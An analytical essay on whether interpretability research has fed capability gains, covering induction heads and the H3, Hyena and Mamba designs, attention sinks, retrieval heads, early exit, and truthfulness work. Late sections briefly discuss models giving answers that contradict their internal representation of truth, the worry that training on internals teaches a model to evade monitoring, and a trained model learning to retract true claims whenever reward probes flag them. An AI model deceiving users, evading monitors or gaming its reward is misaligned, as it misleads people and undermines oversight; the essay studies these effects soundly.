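Fu and colleagues credit interpretability work on the mechanisms of transformers, which they say "informed the design of H3" and their choice of tests. They also say that linear attention, an approximation of attention that uses less compute, loosely inspired H3 and was the source of its multiplications.

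### Hyena, and what the simple tests missed

Two months after H3, a team with several of the same members presented another alternative to attention in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Hyena replaces H3's state space memories with long convolutions, which add up earlier tokens using weights that depend on how far back each token is. It alternates these convolutions with multiplications, and H3 is a special case of this design.

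Poli and colleagues describe their design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made the recall tests harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and used the results to choose between versions of the convolution. On associative recall with 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2 percent and H3's was 0.6 percent. The designs' ranking on the tests also matched their ranking on ordinary text. A Hyena language model with 355 million parameters had a perplexity of 9.2, compared with 9.1 for a transformer that needed about a fifth more computation to train.

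The forum post about H3 quoted an even stronger acknowledgment from the Hyena team, that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things. The acknowledgments in the April 21, 2023 version of the Hyena paper contain no such sentence. That version still describes a clear role for interpretability in the design, but as a source of tests.

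The tests turned out to be too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models of five designs on the same data and found that H3, Hyena and similar models still trailed transformers by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They then looked at which tokens the models got wrong. If an article mentions "Zadie Okafor" and later "Zadie" again, a model can predict "Okafor" by recalling the earlier mention. Tokens of this kind, excluding word pairs so common that a model could have memorised them in training, made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap.

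Recall tokens can account for most of the gap between two models even though they are only 6.4 percent of all tokens. For example, if one model's average error is 0.10 higher than another's overall and 1.2 higher on the recall tokens, those tokens contribute 0.064 × 1.2, or about 0.077, which is 77 percent of the gap. In the actual results, a transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

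H3 and Hyena had passed the earlier recall tests almost perfectly, but those tests had only one question per sequence, always at the end, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model must answer many questions at varying positions with a vocabulary of about 8,000. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", it might have to give the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn. Two-layer attention models solved this with an internal width of 64 numbers per token at every length tested, up to 512 tokens. H3, Hyena and similar designs needed a width at least equal to the sequence length, because their convolution weights are fixed while the distance between a key and its repetition varies.

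The most informative experiment added attention to three layers of a simple convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at certain tokens:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Convolution model alone | 11.01 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 |
| With attention at tokens that had appeared before | 9.54 |
| With attention at all tokens | 8.59 |
| Transformer | 9.44 |

Attention at repeated tokens closed nearly all the gap, while attention at random tokens made the model worse. The researchers changed where the model could do recall and saw the effect on ordinary text, which is better evidence that recall matters for language modelling than a correlation between test scores and perplexity.

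Arora and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability inspired their work, and they use the term "mechanistic design" for turning its explanations into new architectures. But they found the 82 percent without examining any activations, by comparing models' predictions, which requires only the trained models and some text.

### Mamba's selective memory

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, took a different approach to the same weakness. They let the current token determine how the memory changes. In the simplest case, the model computes a gate g between 0 and 1 from the token and then sets

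memory_new = (1 − g) × memory_old + g × input

If the memory holds 4 and the input is 9, a gate of 0 keeps the 4, while a gate of 1 replaces it with 9. A model can therefore skip a filler word and store a name, which it could not do with a fixed rule.

Gu and Dao say that two tests gave them the intuition for selection. One was the induction head test, which they say comes from mechanistic interpretability and is "surprisingly predictive" of in-context learning. The other was selective copying, in which the model must remember tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A standard state space layer scored 18.3 percent on selective copying, and the same layer with selection scored 97.0 percent. H3 scored 57.0 percent, which suggested that its multiplications had solved only part of the problem. On the induction head test, a Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens made no mistakes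 on sequences of a million. No other design worked on sequences more than twice its training length.

The gains carried over to language. On a set of standard tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 percent. Pythia transformers trained on the same data averaged 59.1 percent at the same size and 61.7 percent at 6.9 billion parameters. Mamba also generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

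Interpretability research deserves only part of the credit for this. Selective copying had appeared in 2019 under another name, as a variation on an older memory test for recurrent networks. Gu and Dao also prove that the gate in the equation above, long familiar from recurrent networks, is a special case of their selection mechanism. Earlier researchers had tried limited forms of selection in state space models. According to Gu and Dao, the main obstacle was speed. When the rule changes with each token, the model can't use the fast calculation over the whole text at once that a fixed rule allows. They solved this with an algorithm that keeps the memory in the fastest part of the graphics processor. The recall tests showed why selection was useful, but they didn't help solve the speed problem.

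### From test to standard procedure

Later researchers made such tests a routine part of designing models. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) set out a procedure for comparing candidate designs on six small tasks, including selective copying and three kinds of recall, and examined how the results relate to performance at larger scale. *Geometric SSM* (2025) tested a new state space model on the induction head task and on a harder version whose trigger is several tokens long. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proved that one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer can solve selective copying.

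All three use a task that a model can pass with any mechanism. *Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) instead started from the induction circuit. An ordinary transformer needs a second layer for this circuit only because a position does not at first carry information about the previous token, so Maitra added the change from one token to the next directly to the queries and keys. A one-layer model with this addition scored 83.4 percent on associative recall, against 1.2 percent without it. This is probably the most direct use of the induction-head explanation in a new design, but Maitra's main language model has only 125 million parameters, and the paper has a single author.

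Okpekpe and Orvieto also question what the recall tests measure. In more than 3,000 training runs, they found that Mamba and Hyena succeed only within a narrow range of learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training), while attention works across a wide range. The settings that Arora and colleagues tried could miss the narrow range entirely. With better tuning, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its internal width. Hyena still clearly trailed attention when its width was small, so tuning explains only part of the gap.

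They also found that Mamba can learn recall with a single layer, and that its progress during training shows no clear sign of induction heads forming. If so, a rival to the transformer can succeed without copying the circuit that Olsson and colleagues discovered, as long as it performs the same function.

### What would have happened without the paper?

The teams are open about their older sources, and most of the ingredients turn out to predate the discovery of induction heads:

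| Ingredient | Earlier source |
|---|---|
| State space memory for long histories | HiPPO, a 2020 method for compressing a sequence's history |
| Associative recall | Models of human memory from 1969; tests of recurrent networks in 2014 and 2016 |
| Multiplication between signals | Gates in recurrent networks from the 1990s; linear attention in 2020 |
| Selective copying | A "denoising" task from 2019 |
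| Memory that depends on the input | Gates in recurrent networks; a limited version for state space models in 2020 |

Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the associative recall task to Olsson and colleagues, but the history in *Zoology* shows that the task is decades older. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it. Three of the six researchers behind H3, including Dao, had worked on HiPPO two years earlier. They already knew that state space models were worse than transformers at language, which gave them good reason to look for the cause.

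So someone would probably have found the recall problem without the induction-head paper. Chan gives interpretability little credit for Mamba because studying models on toy tasks was not a new idea, and that reason applies at least as well to H3.

The ingredients had been available for years, but the designs of 2022 still failed the recall tests. Neither S4D nor Gated State Spaces, both released that year, could reliably recall a value from a list of four key-value pairs. H3 followed nine months after the induction-head paper. A recall test from 2016 was one of many memory tests, and designers had no particular reason to think that passing it would improve a language model. Olsson and colleagues gave them one by linking this kind of copying to in-context learning. Fu, Poli, Gu and their co-workers all cite this link when they introduce their tests.

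The paper therefore most plausibly led a capable group to the right test sooner, though how much sooner is a guess. The error analysis in *Zoology* reached the same diagnosis another way a year after H3, but it wasn't an independent rediscovery, because *Zoology* followed up the recall tests that H3 and Hyena had made popular. Without the paper, the diagnosis might have come several months to a year or so later. Mamba might have been delayed less, since it also depended on recurrent gates and a faster algorithm.

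Baker's explanation for why general research spills over is that a broad understanding of networks should have many easy uses. In this case, the most widely used result was a test that designers could run on any model, with little compute, to see what it lacked. H3's shift appears to translate the two-head circuit, and Maitra's design starts from that circuit, but developing Hyena and Mamba required only the test, not an understanding of the circuit.

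### Chan's doubts and the models that followed

In 2023, Lawrence Chan replied to the forum post about H3. He said H3 was one of the reasons he and Hobbhahn had written their own post about whether to publish interpretability research. Chan wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or "persisted with scaling". He cited the Bitter Lesson, the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat structure that people build in by hand. Exceptions included attention itself and the connections that carry activity past each layer unchanged. Still, he thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction.

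He was right about H3 and Hyena themselves. The largest H3 model with published results had 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest Hyena model had well under one billion. *Zoology* soon showed that both still had a recall problem. In Gu and Dao's comparison from late 2023, the largest H3 hybrid averaged 58.0 percent, slightly behind an ordinary Pythia transformer of similar size, which averaged 59.1 percent.

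Chan's conclusion is harder to maintain for the designs that came after the models he was judging. Gu and Dao call H3 the basis of the best-known state space architectures, and Mamba's block is a simplified version of it. In 2025, Okpekpe and Orvieto wrote that recurrent networks were again being used in state-of-the-art language models of industrial size, and gave the work of Alibaba's Qwen team as their example. H3's general approach, replacing attention with a memory that needs less computation, has therefore remained in use longer than the models Chan was judging.

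That does not mean the industrial models resulted from interpretability research. Okpekpe and Orvieto mention Qwen as an example of a model that uses the design, but do not discuss why its developers chose it. They trace the revival of recurrent networks to S4, a 2021 state space model that predates the induction-head paper and beat attention on tests with very long sequences.

Recall findings are most relevant to the narrower decision of how much attention to keep in a model that mostly uses a less compute-intensive alternative. Okpekpe and Orvieto cite studies in which transformers outperform state space models on tasks that depend on copying or in-context learning, and the experiment with attention at repeated tokens suggests why a few attention layers would help. But designers were adding attention layers before they had this explanation. The designers of Gated State Spaces had improved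 their model this way six months before H3, and Arora and colleagues remark that earlier work had shown such hybrids to be effective without explaining why they needed attention.

The developers of a deployed hybrid could have arrived at its mixture of layers by trying several and keeping the best, so the mixture's agreement with the recall findings is not by itself evidence of spillover. The evidence would be much stronger if the developers had used recall results to decide how many attention layers to keep or where to put them. The influence on the research models is documented, because the teams name the tests that guided them. For the industrial models, the credit induction heads deserve depends on how much of the progress since S4 came from those tests rather than from faster algorithms and ordinary trial and error.

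## Has research on attention and layers made models cheaper to run?

The work on induction heads influenced how people design new models, and other findings about general mechanisms may have made existing models cheaper to run. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step its attention heads use the keys and values of the earlier tokens. The model stores these in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them. The cache grows with every token and can become larger than the model itself.

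Whether a saving counts as capability spillover depends on who made the finding and why. If a team studies a model's internals in order to cut costs, the result is ordinary capabilities research.

### Attention sinks

One way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that a model's predictions become far worse as soon as the first few tokens drop out. They tested Llama-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on a book of 65,000 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158 when the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.40 when it held the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

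The explanation lies in the softmax, the formula that turns a head's scores into weights:

weight on token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

A head's attention weights always add up to one, so the weight still has to go somewhere when no token is useful. Models learn to put it on the first tokens, which every later token can attend to. Xiao and his co-authors called these tokens attention sinks.

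Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of 100 irrelevant tokens a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the first token gets 148/248, or 60 percent of the attention, and each of the others gets 0.4 percent. If the first token is removed from the cache, the others get 1 percent each. This head, like many others, then passes on two and a half times as much from the irrelevant tokens.

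The researchers' method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside the recent ones. With it, models ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens. They ran up to 22.2 times as fast as with the only workable alternative the team knew, which recalculated the recent window for every new token. A chatbot using StreamingLLM can continue a conversation indefinitely, but the method doesn't extend the model's memory, so the chatbot can't look up anything that has left the window.

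Later experiments support the softmax explanation. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), removing the requirement that attention weights add up to one lowered a measure of sinks from 45 percent to about 2 percent in models with a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a small test task, where a model without the requirement formed no sink and was about as accurate as one with it.

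StreamingLLM was efficiency research from the start. Its first author, Guangxuan Xiao, writes in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* that it began during a 2023 internship at Meta, where he had to make a model handle conversations longer than those it was trained on. He describes mapping the model's attention after the sliding window had failed. Interpretability researchers had noticed a similar pattern in 2019 in BERT, an early language model from Google, which put a surprising amount of attention on separator tokens and full stops. They suggested that attention heads did this when their usual function didn't apply. Xiao mentions that work as a precedent, not as the source of his idea.

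Researchers put attention sinks to practical use before most of the detailed explanations of them appeared. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 200 studies and found that researchers began by using sinks in 2023, turned to studying their causes in 2024 and started designing models to avoid them in 2025.

### Do newer models build in sinks or remove them?

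Several developers now design attention heads so that spare attention can go somewhere other than the first token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two openly released models in which every head has a learned number in the denominator of the softmax. In the example above, a learned sink with a score of 5 would take the 60 percent even if the first token were gone, and the 100 remaining tokens would share the other 40 percent. The model card calls this "similar to" attention sinks and cites earlier work. MIT HAN Lab makes the stronger claim that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM.

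The clearest evidence of a lower running cost comes from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). In this model, 39 of the 48 layers can attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which reduces the cache for long texts nearly sixfold. Windows this short usually make a model worse. Xiaomi tested whether learned sinks prevent that by training versions of a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, and measured their accuracy in percent on general knowledge (MMLU), varied reasoning (BBH) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

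| Attention | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The windows produce the saving, but without the learned sink they reduce accuracy on two of the three tests. Xiaomi took the design from gpt-oss and says the theory behind sinks is still unsettled, so using them evidently didn't require a complete explanation.

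*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same device and cites both OpenAI and StreamingLLM. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's cache is about 2 percent the size of a common baseline, but the developers attribute this mainly to merging the stored entries of many tokens into one. The Chinese company MiniMax tried a learned sink and left it out. According to *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), it did not consistently improve predictions, and some heads still used the first token as a sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) also found first-token sinks in gpt-oss.

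*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, removes sinks in another way. It multiplies each head's output by gate values between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token. A head with nothing to contribute can then output almost nothing without needing a sink. The gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. It also lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters and made training more stable. The model takes less than 2 percent longer to run, so the gate improves quality but doesn't reduce running costs.

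The gate is now in production models. *TokenGate* (2026) describes it in every fourth layer of a small Qwen3.5 model, and Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has it as well. (The gate did not have its published effect in their own experiments, but those used models of about a million parameters.)

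It is less clear that developers adopted the gate because of sinks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, presents the gate as a fix for sinks. Qiu and colleagues describe their project as a systematic comparison of more than 30 ways to add gates, which recurrent networks had long used. They attribute the improvement to two other properties of the gate and report the disappearance of sinks as a further effect. Research on sinks gave them a measurement and an explanation, but they could have found the best gate from test scores alone.

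### Retrieval heads and the size of the cache

StreamingLLM loses everything outside its window because it shortens the memory of every head. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long document, asked the model about it and recorded which heads attended most strongly to the token the model was copying. Fewer than 5 percent of heads did this regularly. If only these retrieval heads need the whole text, the model can discard most of what the other heads store.

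To see what is at stake, consider Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. It has 32 layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, and every key and value is a list of 128 numbers that take two bytes each. Counting keys and values separately, one token needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

For 1,048,576 tokens, the cache takes up 137 gigabytes, while a large graphics processor might have 80 gigabytes of memory. If half of the sets keep only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256, those sets need about 25 megabytes in total. The other half still need 69 gigabytes, so the cache is about half its former size. The model's weights take up another 16 gigabytes, which brings the total to about 85 gigabytes, slightly more than the processor can hold.

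Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, turned this idea into a working method. For each set of keys and values, they mixed two versions of the head's output:

output = α × (attention to everything) + (1 − α) × (attention to first and recent tokens)

They trained only the α values, not the model's weights. The training rewarded outputs close to the original model's on a task that involved recalling passkeys hidden in a long text, and it penalised high α values. Sets that ended up with a high α kept their full cache. Training takes a few hours on eight graphics processors.

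In models where every head has its own keys and values, DuoAttention cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and made generation up to 2.18 times as fast. In models like Llama-3-8B, where several heads share a set of keys and values, the factors were up to 1.67 and 1.50. Accuracy on the hidden-sentence test stayed close to the original when DuoAttention kept a full cache for a quarter of the sets in the first kind of model and half in the second. Llama-3-8B could handle 3.3 million tokens on one processor when its weights and cache were also stored at lower precision.

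A quarter or a half is far more than the 5 percent Wu and colleagues found. Xiao and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any head that changes the model's output when that head loses access to the middle of the text. Also, where heads share keys and values, one important head is enough to make the whole set worth keeping.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* gives another reason for caution about small fixed sets of heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked which heads were retrieving at each step of generation instead of averaging over many texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a typical step, but 238 were active at least once. The active heads changed a great deal from one token to the next. Switching off the heads active at each step damaged recall much more than switching off the same number from a fixed list of the best retrievers.

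This limits how far a fixed selection of heads can shrink the cache, though it doesn't refute DuoAttention, which keeps many more heads than such a list and did well on the same kind of test. Four heads share each set of keys and values in Llama-3.1-8B, so 238 heads could depend on as few as 60 of its 256 sets or as many as 238. In the second case, hardly any set would be safe to cut permanently. Lin and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity predicts, a token or two ahead, which heads will retrieve information. A future system might use that to load the right keys and values just before they are needed, although the researchers demonstrated only the prediction, not any savings.

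Of the three routes, this one comes closest to real spillover. Wu and colleagues wanted to explain how models find facts in long texts, and Lin and colleagues count the study as mechanistic interpretability. But Wu and colleagues already named a smaller cache, fewer hallucinations and better reasoning as possible uses. Efficiency researchers had also helped make the finding. Two of the five researchers, Guangxuan Xiao and Yao Fu, were among those who presented DuoAttention six months later.

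DuoAttention also took less from the earlier study than the shared term "retrieval heads" suggests. Xiao and colleagues rejected that study's way of finding these heads because attention scores can miss heads that matter to the output. HeadKV, another method from 2024, borrowed more directly, using retrieval scores to decide how much of the cache each head should keep.

### The logit lens and early exit

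The third route saves computation by skipping layers. After a transformer's last layer, an output step turns the model's activity into a prediction. The logit lens applies that step after an earlier layer:

provisional prediction at layer n = output step (activity after layer n)

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 out of curiosity about how GPT-2 arrives at its predictions. The method shows the model's provisional guess at each layer, and these guesses often settled on the final answer well before the last layer.

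Bereska and Gavves gave the logit lens as an example of a finding that saves computation, but engineers had already built networks that could stop before their last layer, such as BranchyNet for image recognition in 2016. In 2019, *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues) matched the accuracy of an ordinary translation model while using less than a quarter of the layers in the part that writes the translation.

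*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for text generation in general. Its system, CALM, estimates after each layer whether the prediction is ready. The estimate can be the gap in probability between the two most likely next tokens, how little the activity has changed since the previous layer, or the output of a small trained classifier. If the estimate passes a threshold, the model skips the remaining layers.

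When a token skips layers, later tokens may still need its keys and values from those layers. CALM fills the gap by copying the activity from the layer where the token stopped. The researchers also set the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, the quality of the finished text would stay within a set tolerance of the full model's. In tests on summarisation, translation and question answering, CALM reduced computation enough for a potential speedup of up to three times. CALM was designed for efficiency and continues the older work on early exit.

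Interpretability researchers have also achieved this kind of saving. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues translated the contributions of MLP blocks into words, much as the logit lens does for a whole layer. They used the results to reduce toxic output from GPT-2 by almost half and to build an early-exit rule that saved 20 percent of the computation on average, a modest saving next to CALM's. One general finding therefore led to both a safety use and a capability use.

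Later work suggests that stopping once a prediction settles saves only a limited amount of computation. In *LayerSkip* (2024), a team at Meta read the prediction after every layer of a 32-layer Llama model as it wrote code, and found that a token needed about 23 layers on average. Even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. This finding led the team to train models to make good predictions in earlier layers. In the trained models, the first layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check them together, which made summarisation up to 2.16 times as fast.

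Drafting and checking can also work without early exit. Xiaomi adds three small prediction blocks to the model to produce the drafts, and reports generation up to 2.6 times as fast.

### When efficiency researchers make the findings themselves

Researchers who wanted to make models cheaper to run chose to study where attention goes, which attention heads need the whole text, and at which layer predictions stop changing. Knowing whether a model was deceptive would not have helped them. Their choices support Baker's premise that knowledge of general mechanisms can easily be used in many ways to improve capabilities.

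These cases give less support to the prediction that an interpretability project on a general mechanism will cause such gains, because efficiency teams can study the inside of models without help from interpretability researchers. If interpretability researchers had not published the BERT observation and the logit lens, StreamingLLM and CALM would probably have appeared at about the same time. The case of retrieval heads is less certain, but the overlap between the retrieval heads team and the DuoAttention team suggests that DuoAttention's developers might have discovered on their own that different heads have different functions.

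None of the three routes began with safety research. These savings would probably have happened even if safety researchers had followed Baker's advice and avoided studying general mechanisms.

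## Can research on truthfulness and hallucination improve a model's abilities?

If Baker's claim is right, research on a safety property should rarely make models more capable. Truthfulness is a harder test of that prediction than most topics, because a model that makes fewer false statements is both safer to rely on and better at answering questions.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Only accuracy is plainly a capability, so they advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on the other two.

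Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90 percent confidence every time. Teaching it ten of the missing facts would raise its accuracy to 70 percent, and it could use those facts in any task that needs them. Better calibration would lower its stated confidence to 60 percent, which warns the user but doesn't correct any answers. A model is honest when it asserts what it represents internally as true. If it repeats popular myths on five of the questions it gets wrong while its internal activity favours the right answers, making it honest would raise the score from 60 to 65 without teaching it any new facts.

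A project that aims only at honesty can still raise a model's accuracy score. Whether this makes the model more capable depends on whether "capable" means how much knowledge the model has stored or how much of it a user can get out. A developer selling a question-answering service would care about how much users can get.

### Steering models towards true answers

In 2023, researchers introduced two steering methods to try to close this gap between the knowledge stored in a model and the answers it gives. Li and colleagues developed one of them, inference-time intervention, which was inspired by the Othello study. They looked for directions in a model's activity that causally affect what it writes, then shifted the activity along those directions to make the text more truthful.

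The other, *Representation Engineering* by Zou and colleagues, tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard version, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability.

Zou and colleagues first tried to read the right answer from inside the model. They showed it a question with a possible answer, ended the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and recorded the activity at the last token. After doing this for a few examples, they took the differences between pairs of recordings and found the direction along which those differences varied most. They could then score any new answer by how far its activity lay along that direction. For comparison, they also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a range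 where they derived the direction from three different sets of examples:

| Model size | Standard scoring | Asking for a rating | Reading the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

The largest model did worst under standard scoring and best when the researchers read its internal activity. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model often gives answers that contradict its own internal concept of truth, which they call dishonesty. A milder explanation is that language models learn to predict text, and people often write down popular myths. Either way, the model had the information it needed, but extracting it didn't always require interpretability. Asking the largest model for a rating gained 29 points, compared with at most 40 from reading the direction. For the middle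 model, asking worked about as well as reading the direction, and only the smallest model clearly needed the internal reading.

The researchers then changed the model's answers. They ran each input once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and added the difference in activity back into the model. This raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 35.9 to 54.0 percent, close to that of GPT-4, a far larger model. The method also more than tripled the computation needed for each answer. Another version, which trains small additions to the model's weights to produce a similar effect, reached 47.5 percent with almost no extra computation per answer. Telling the model to be truthful, without these changes, did not help.

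In a checklist taken from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the team on this project, which included Hendrycks and Mazeika, denied any broad gain in general capabilities. Some of the team's results seem at odds with that denial. On five ordinary question-answering tests, covering science, common sense and reading comprehension, picking answers by an internal direction for correctness outperformed prompting the model with worked examples. A model's accuracy on standard tests also rose as the team trained it to be more honest.

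The assessment is fair if the lack of "broad" gains means that a steered model does not become better at planning or programming. It is harder to defend for question answering, because Hendrycks and Mazeika had classed higher accuracy there as a capability gain. Research on honesty did improve that accuracy, but only as far as the models' existing knowledge allowed.

### Why hallucinations are expensive to train away

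A hallucination is a false claim that a model presents as fact. Developers want to reduce hallucinations with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is graded, and training makes the highly graded attempts more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming because a program can check an answer with very little compute. Checking a claim about a historical figure requires a knowledgeable person or a second model with web search, and training needs millions of checks.

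Researchers had already used probes to watch for hallucinations as a model writes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used such probes as the grader. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their data came from Obeso and colleagues' (2025) set of about 20,000 questions, which call for long factual answers in fields such as biology, law and history.

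Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1905. The method then has four steps:

1. A first probe reads Gemma's activity token by token and marks the stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the chance that the claim is false. If the estimate passes a threshold, the claim goes to the next step.
3. In a separate prompt, Gemma has to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and write a suitable sentence. A retraction might admit that the year is uncertain, while a correction might give 1903.
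4. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections. Each estimates the chance that the new sentence has properly dealt with the error.

The team trained all four probes to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model that could search the web. The probes therefore learned which patterns in Gemma's activity correlate with the judgments of a better-informed model.

Leaving aside some adjustments, the reward for an attempt was

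reward = legibility × relevance × probe's estimate

The original Gemma judged the first two by reading the text. Maintaining the claim earned nothing, and retracting it earned at most 65 percent of the full reward, so that Gemma would give the right fact when it could.

Prasad and colleagues ran each attempt through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the reward probes to that copy's activity. The model being trained could therefore raise its reward by writing different text, but not by rearranging its own activity. This was their answer to the wider worry that training on a model's internals teaches it to evade monitoring.

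### Where the 58 percent comes from

With the whole system running, false claims fell by 58 percent. The results for the individual runs show what this meant for a typical answer, which at first contained about 64 checkable claims:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 |
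| After counting the errors they resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first ten points come from a change in the model that remains when the probes are removed. Its answers still contained about 63 claims, as many as before, so it had not simply learned to say less.

The largest share of the reduction comes from interrupting the answer. After Gemma retracts a false date, it is less likely to build on that date in the next paragraph, and it also seems to become more careful in general. Much of this effect needs no reinforcement learning. Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the untrained model achieved a reduction of about 25 points through interruption. The errors it resolved bring its total to roughly 31 points, more than half of the headline figure.

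The last 13 points are the net result of gains and losses. The probes caught 56 percent of the false claims that remained. Of those, Gemma corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest. But the probes also mistakenly flagged nearly one true claim per answer. Before training, Gemma left 29 to 44 percent of these true claims intact, but afterwards it left almost none. Maintaining a claim earned no reward, so Gemma had learned to back down whenever the probes flagged one.

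Gemma replaced only about 1.2 of its original 17.5 errors per answer with the right fact. About 3 percent of answers went badly wrong. In one, Gemma was explaining a Supreme Court case when it wrongly retracted its claim to have heard of the case, then kept interrupting itself to repeat the retraction.

Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the results, so the method may have learned to match Gemini's mistakes as well as its correct judgments. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk.

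### Did Gemma become more able?

The trained model performed much like the original on ten standard benchmarks. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, and the other nine scores moved by a point or less. Prasad and colleagues also had Gemini compare pairs of answers without telling it which model had written each one. It picked the trained model's answer as the better one 50.9 percent of the time.

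These results suggest that the trained Gemma improved on what *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* would call the safety measure, reliability, but not on the capability measure, general ability. The evidence is weaker for mathematics, however. The original model scored 23.3 percent on the MATH benchmark in the team's own evaluation, while Google reports 83.8 percent. The team suggests that differences in prompts and in how the software extracts answers may explain the gap. If the team's evaluation greatly understates the model's mathematical ability, it could easily fail to detect a change in that ability.

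The long answers, however, did become more accurate, and people often give chatbots this kind of task. Subtracting the false claims from the total leaves about 46 claims per answer for the original model and 49.5 for the full system, even though the full system's answers contained fewer claims overall. The second figure should be about one lower, because Gemma wrongly took back some true claims. A reader therefore gets slightly more correct information and much less false information.

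The gain did not require new knowledge. In one experiment, Gemma wrote 256 responses to each flagged claim before this training. Choosing among them with the reward probes properly resolved about 34 percent of the real errors, compared with about 22 percent when Gemma graded its own responses in writing. Gemma's internal activity evidently held information about which response was better that its written grades did not reflect. Goodfire suggests that Gemma may not reliably detect whether a task calls for fact or fiction, that earlier training may have rewarded confident invention, or that the mechanisms for checking facts may be poorly connected to those for generating text.

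As with steering, the method brought out ability the model already had. How much this counts against Baker's claim also depends on whether hallucination is a safety property. A model can hallucinate with no intention to deceive and no hidden goal, and people would want to fix that even in a model they knew to be safe. The team's stated aims also went beyond safety, since it hopes that features will help people "intentionally design models with desirable capabilities".

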